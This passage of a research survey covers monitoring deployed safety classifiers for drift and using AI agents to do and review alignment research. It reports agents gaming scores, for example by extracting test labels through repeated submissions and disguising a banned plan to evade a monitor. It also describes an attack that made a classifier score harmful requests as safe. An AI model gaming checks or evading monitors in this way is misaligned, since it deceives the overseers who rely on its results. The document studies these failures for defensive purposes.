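When a developer doesn't know which shift to expect, it can watch the classifier's own output for changes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a method that needs no labels once it is running:

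1. Save the classifier's scores on 100 or 200 ordinary requests as a fixed reference.
2. Keep a sliding window of the same number of most recent scores.
3. After each request, compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D = max over s of |F_window(s) − F_reference(s)|, where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 4% of reference scores and 30% of recent scores exceed 0.5, then D is at least 0.26.
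4. Before deployment, run the procedure on 50 streams without a shift and record the largest D in each. Set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima.
5. Raise an alarm when D exceeds the threshold.

The fourth step controls false alarms. A test repeated after every request has many chances to raise one, so a threshold designed for a single test would be too low. Setting the threshold from each stream's maximum accounts for the repetition, but only for streams of the same length and kind.

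Leong ran 800 tests with four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. In 694 of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, the alarm came after about 40 shifted requests on average. The other 106 tests failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts.

The false-alarm rate for a stream of 500 requests was between 2% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier. The true rate could be higher, because the streams used to measure it overlapped with those used to set the threshold. A service that ran this test on a million requests a day would process 2,000 such streams and get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily. To reduce these, it would have to calibrate on much longer streams or test only a sample of requests.

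These shifts were also easy to detect, because each stream changed abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only a fixed share of the traffic changed, that share had to reach 20% for the test to detect the shift at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a shift in 4% of the traffic, but took about 930 requests to do so.

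Scores can also change without a loss of accuracy, for example when the base rate rises. When Leong mixed harmless requests from several sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

More seriously, a classifier's accuracy can fall without a change in its scores. Leong streamed 22 harmful requests that an attack had altered so that one classifier scored them as safe. The monitor on that classifier missed the shift in 38 of 40 tests. Even without an attack, a classifier might score an unfamiliar kind of harm as safe, and its scores would then look like those on ordinary traffic. A change in the developer's policy can also make the classifier less accurate, and it doesn't affect the scores at all.

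### Adding a few human labels

Labels are needed to detect a loss of accuracy rather than just a change in the scores. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a small number of labels. It uses prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge's scores with a human-labelled sample, and repeats the calculation as new inputs arrive.

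At each step in their experiments, the monitor received one input with a true label and 15 without. A second model labelled all 16. With U for the monitored model's error rate on the 15 inputs according to the second model, L_true for its error on the remaining input according to the true label, and L_model for its error there according to the second model, the estimate is

error = η × U + (L_true − η × L_model)

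The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. The estimate uses only the true labels when η = 0, and the calculation becomes the same as the one for correcting a judge's scores when η = 1. The method adjusts η according to how well the second model's labels have agreed with the true labels so far.

The monitor averages these estimates since deployment and computes a lower confidence bound on the average. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper confidence bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit that the developer sets, no matter how bad the second model is. Zhang and colleagues set this limit to a generous 25% by default.

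They tested this on a small Qwen model that answered benchmark questions, which became harder from step 200. The true average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 when the monitor used the true labels alone, and at about step 500 when it also used the second model. This shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220, or by 12%. Stronger labelling models helped more, but even with GPT-4.1 the alarm came at about step 450, roughly 170 steps late.

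Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment, because a long run of good results offsets a recent decline in the average. In this experiment, the true average took 80 bad steps to pass the limit after 200 good ones. If the same sudden change had come after 2,000 good steps, the average would have taken 800 bad steps to pass it. A developer can restart the average at intervals, but must then divide the false-alarm allowance among those intervals.

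The rarity of harmful inputs is a bigger obstacle for a safety classifier. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the 500 labelled inputs before the alarm would contain an average of 0.5 harmful inputs. The developer could use them to estimate the false-positive rate fairly well, but would learn almost nothing about the miss rate. To estimate the miss rate, the developer would need to label mostly requests with high suspicion scores, correct the estimate for that selection, and add test cases with known harmful content.

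### Repairing a classifier without retraining it

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, leave the classifier unchanged and correct its verdicts. They train two small probes on the classifier's internal activations, one for cases it labels safe and one for cases it labels unsafe. Each probe estimates the probability that the verdict is wrong under the developer's written policy. If the estimate exceeds one half, the system reverses the verdict.

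One probe checks "safe" verdicts for harm the classifier let through, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless items it blocked. Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons. Across three classifiers and two datasets, they caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had let through. Their effect on how often harmless items were blocked was mixed. For Llama Guard 3, that rate rose from 4.9% to 8.0% on one dataset and fell from 4.1% to 2.6% on the other.

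The method can also handle some concept drift. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule under which an assistant violates the policy just by agreeing to help with a harmful request. On one dataset, the two classifiers that had never learned this rule originally caught violations of it at a rate about 12 percentage points lower than for the rules they had learned. The probes reduced the gap to less than two points.

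To keep up with changing traffic, the system counts how often the probes consider a verdict likely to be wrong. If the count stays high, it raises an alarm and starts a repair:

1. Label 300 fresh items and refit the probes.
2. Test the new probes on a separate set of 300 labelled items.
3. Accept them if recall has fallen, and needless blocking has risen, by no more than five percentage points from before the shift.
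4. Otherwise label more, up to four rounds. If that fails too, fine-tune the classifier itself.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 shifts by gradually mixing in a category of harm absent from the probes' training data. The procedure repaired 79 of them without changing the classifier, using a median of 600 labels and at most 1,500.

Calling all of these probes "repaired" overstates the result. The new probes had better recall than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 cases, and the median change was 1.4 points. Each recall figure had a standard error of three to seven points, so some probes could have met the five-point tolerance by luck. In other cases, the shift had probably done little damage.

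The alarm went off in 14 of 90 streams that had no shift, and each false alarm would require hundreds of labels. When there was a shift, the new category typically made up about 11.5% of traffic before the alarm went off. In a further test with several shifts in a row, two campaigns triggered no alarm because earlier repairs had already set the monitor's baseline to a high level of harmful traffic. No traffic was labelled without an alarm, so Sandoval and Topcu could not tell whether those two shifts had done harm.

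The labels came from GPT-5-Nano, a small language model applying the written policy. Its chance-corrected agreement with human labels was good, at 0.84 on one dataset and 0.77 on the other. However, the method would not correct errors from a shift that misled both the classifier and the labeller. The developer also needs access to the classifier's activations, which may not be available if the classifier is rented through an online service.

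Xin and colleagues instead update the classifier, giving extra weight to recent examples it is likely to get wrong. They also tested a real shift by training on older online comments and testing on later ones. The update raised recall on toxic comments from 84.5% to 87.8%. On a different dataset of hate speech, a larger shift, recall rose from 71.1% to 85.2%. This method needs fresh labels too, because choosing the examples requires true labels for the recent comments.

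### Fresh labels as a standing cost

A validation result applies to a particular watched model, policy and period of traffic, and it no longer holds once the watched model is replaced. The developer can still reuse the labels on old user requests, which remain correct unless the policy has changed, by running those requests through the new model, recording the new activations and retraining the probe. Labels on the old model's answers are less useful because the new model writes different answers, and a classifier's error rates can change with the model it judges, as they do in safety audits.

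A developer that releases a model every two months and labels 1,300 new cases each time, 300 harmful and 1,000 harmless, would spend 650 hours a year on labelling at five minutes a case. If the classifier catches all 300 harmful cases, its miss rate on such cases is probably below about 1%. A large company can afford this labelling, but only if it deliberately finds or writes the harmful cases. Finding 300 in random traffic at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean reading about 300,000 requests.

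Labelling shouldn't happen only at releases. A new policy requires relabelling the cases it affects, and a score monitor can trigger an extra round when traffic changes. Labelling of a small random sample should continue even when the monitor raises no alarm, since several of the shifts described here would not have triggered one.

With no opponent, this task meets the criterion of no optimisation against the check. It doesn't meet the stability criterion, and a monitor that works without labels can't fix that, because λ stays unknown until someone labels new cases. Developers can therefore reasonably delegate continuous monitoring for shifts, and much of the routine labelling, to learned systems. People should still label enough new cases to measure the labelling model's errors, and the decision to keep relying on the classifier should be based on those human labels. A developer that can't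 pay for them after each model change should treat the classifier's current error rates as unknown and limit its authority.

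## Judging alignment research done by AI

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. AI agents now do some of this research and can produce far more than experts have time to read, so developers have reason to want learned evaluators to judge it. People can relabel a safety classifier's cases using a written policy on which requests to block, but there is no such policy for deciding which alignment research is good.

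### Research sorted by how people can test it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they ask only whether a metric, such as how often a model flatters its users, has improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound, how to interpret it and what it predicts. In conceptual research, such as a new theory of how AI systems could go wrong, they can only think and argue, because no experiment or proof can settle the question before someone has to rely on the answer.

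The division depends on the available tests, however hard the idea was to find. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. Applied to learned evaluators, his categories suggest the following limits:

| Kind of work | What a learned evaluator can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
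| Scored by a number | Whether the score rose and whether the code broke any rules | Whether the score measures the right thing |
| Ordinary empirical work | Whether the code matches the description, the results reproduce and the statistics are correct | Whether the experiment answers the question |
| Conceptual work | Whether the argument contradicts itself or ignores a known objection | Whether the argument is right |

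Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging empirical work, because scientists have a good record of judging experiments in fields like physics and biology. He is most worried about conceptual work, since philosophers and forecasters often disagree for a long time. He also points out that experts who judge a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less evidence of that for an AI agent, so they need to check its paper more closely.

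### An open problem with a single score

Anthropic's first large experiment used a problem of the easiest kind. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents' score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

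PGR = (P_student − P_weak) / (P_ceiling − P_weak)

P_weak is the weak teacher's performance, P_student is the strong model's performance after training on the teacher's labels, and P_ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

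The gains only partly held in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the half-point gain was within the noise. They suspect their simple way of reading the model's preferences was to blame, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular models and data.

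The agents also gamed the score in four ways:

- They found shortcuts in the data. On mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best and used it to train the next one.
- They ran the programs in the coding task to find out which were correct, which made both models unnecessary.
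- They extracted the test labels from the scoring system.

The last of these tricks takes only simple arithmetic. In a test of 1,000 items with a gap of 20 percentage points between teacher and ceiling, correcting one wrong answer raises the PGR by 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005. An agent can therefore change one answer, resubmit and learn the right label from whether the score rises or falls. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

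Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Harder test questions from the same subject did not expose the shortcuts, because they contained the same patterns. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught and concluded that people still have to inspect the results and the methods.

### Ten failures and a harder score to game

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied these lessons to ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised ways to train small open models, with about half an hour of training on one processor per attempt. Each problem had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

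closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmarks. The agents never received the test questions, and a learned monitor checked their code for forbidden data before each run.

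For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Selected methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the Petri audits. The Petri result is the most convincing, because the researchers had not used those audits to choose the methods. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

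These methods reduced the failures without eliminating them, and they may have done damage that nobody measured. The researchers checked general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's. On a test with 500 questions and accuracy near 70%, a method could lower accuracy by almost eight points without being rejected.

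In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score in this trial, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of the 39 became a reported result. The 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

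### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues do not treat their results as a direct comparison between people and agents, because the people had to submit an idea without finding out how it scored. The agents could revise their ideas, and the result reported for them is the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the best would look about five points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability. A researcher might have produced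 one that did both after seeing a single result. A fairer test would give people and agents the same number of scored attempts.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that agents can search through many methods cheaply once people have chosen good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work this way, with people then refining the best methods.

### What the original authors saw

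The results were much worse when the agents had no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect distribution shift in a model that works with tables. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

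The agents did all the engineering, which included repairing computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and writing code that reproduced their results. People had to patch a bug in the software around the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Both reviewers nevertheless rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

An automatic check of the code and numbers would have missed most of the reasons. In the paper on tables, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". In the paper on personas, the agent had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied, and one of its measures may have been circular. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to game the evaluation. The agents reported their negative results honestly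 but drew conclusions those results couldn't support.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, in their own way, which could make another approach look worse. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. But the reviewers' objections were specific, and another run on the paper about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same faults.

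### How well language models review research

The same experiment provides some evidence about learned reviewers. Each agent could send its drafts to outside AI reviewing tools and to a copy of itself that received only the paper. The reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. One included the objection that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing would work, which was essentially Nguyen's complaint.

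The reviewers were much worse at showing which faults mattered. They listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The agents' own reviewer usually gave a "weak reject" where the experts gave a clear rejection. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. These rejections seem correct, but a reviewer that rejected every paper would have the same record. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no good papers on which to measure false rejections. A simple next step would be to mix the original authors' papers with the agents' and have the learned reviewer rank them without knowing who wrote which.

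In a separate test, Chen and colleagues made some agents keep proposing methods until a language model judged one sufficiently novel. Novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so the novelty scores didn't predict whether a method would generalise.

Human reviewers are a poor source of ground truth too. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. They disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures fit an acceptance rate of about 25%. Two committees that accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them, so Cohen's kappa is

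κ = (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.33

A learned reviewer could therefore match a human committee and still be unreliable. Committees may agree more about very bad papers, such as the two in this experiment, than about borderline ones.

### Whether checkable parts add up to a checkable whole

One response is to divide research into pieces that are easier to check. A monitor can compare code with its description, and another agent can rerun an experiment. This approach has worked for problems with good benchmarks. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for an agent's lack of "research taste", its sense of which ideas are promising. It also hopes that better methods for learning from weak supervision could eventually train agents to evaluate less clear-cut work.

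Carlsmith more cautiously suggests that developers could first automate empirical research, then use it to test ways of checking conceptual research. For instance, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. He doubts that dividing up the work of evaluation is always enough, because a large team of crowd workers probably couldn't assess new work in string theory no matter how finely they divided the task.

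*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that the most important errors will survive such checks. It focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Dividing a task can still leave subtasks like these, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new model. Agents trained for human approval will also tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice.

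Their other objection is about combining the results of separate pieces of research. Suppose ten papers each report that a new model passed a test for scheming. A safe model has a 90% chance of passing each test, and a scheming model has a 30% chance. If the tests are independent and the odds start even, ten passes raise the odds that the model is safe to 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

Now suppose that all ten tests share an assumption with a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming model passes as easily as a safe one. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then

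0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

For a safe model it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the odds of safety are only 10 to 1. More papers with the same assumption would not improve those odds, even if every paper reported its result correctly.

Other sciences have the same problems, but later experiments often correct their mistakes. Physicists abandoned the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light, after experiments and a better theory. In alignment, a mistaken assurance of safety could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, adds that the field may lack tasks whose outcomes people can safely observe.

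The claim by Bowkis and colleagues rests on argument, and nobody has measured how often such errors would get past review. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues supports part of the argument, since sound engineering still produced two bad papers. But the AI reviewers noticed several faults in framing and interpretation, so a learned evaluator can detect at least some faults of this kind. It remains unclear whether it can tell which ones invalidate a conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues propose useful tests of this, such as hiding errors in a collection of papers or using finished research whose results the model has never encountered.

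### Which research judgments to delegate

The tasks involved in judging alignment research differ most clearly in whether they have a defined target. A benchmark score has a definite value, whereas experts often disagree about whether a paper is important or a safety argument is sound. Checking whether code matches its description is also feasible, and reviewers can see the evidence as long as the developer keeps a record of every run. Without that record, they can't tell whether a result comes from a good method or is just the luckiest of many attempts.

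An agent that works to raise a score is optimising against the check by design, so the hidden benchmarks and untouched audits in the August experiment are necessary. People should replace them once agents or developers have used them to choose methods. Stability can also fail when a method moves to a larger model, as the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests. Independence was weak in that August experiment because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating.

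Errors are tolerable when an evaluator only chooses what to try next. A bad choice among the methods for small models wastes about half an hour of training on one processor. Developers can therefore delegate scoring experiments, checking code and doing a first search for faults in a draft. Experts should decide what to conclude from a body of research about a model's safety, because these decisions have poor labels, slow feedback and possibly irreversible consequences. Before combining the results, they should work out which assumptions the studies share.
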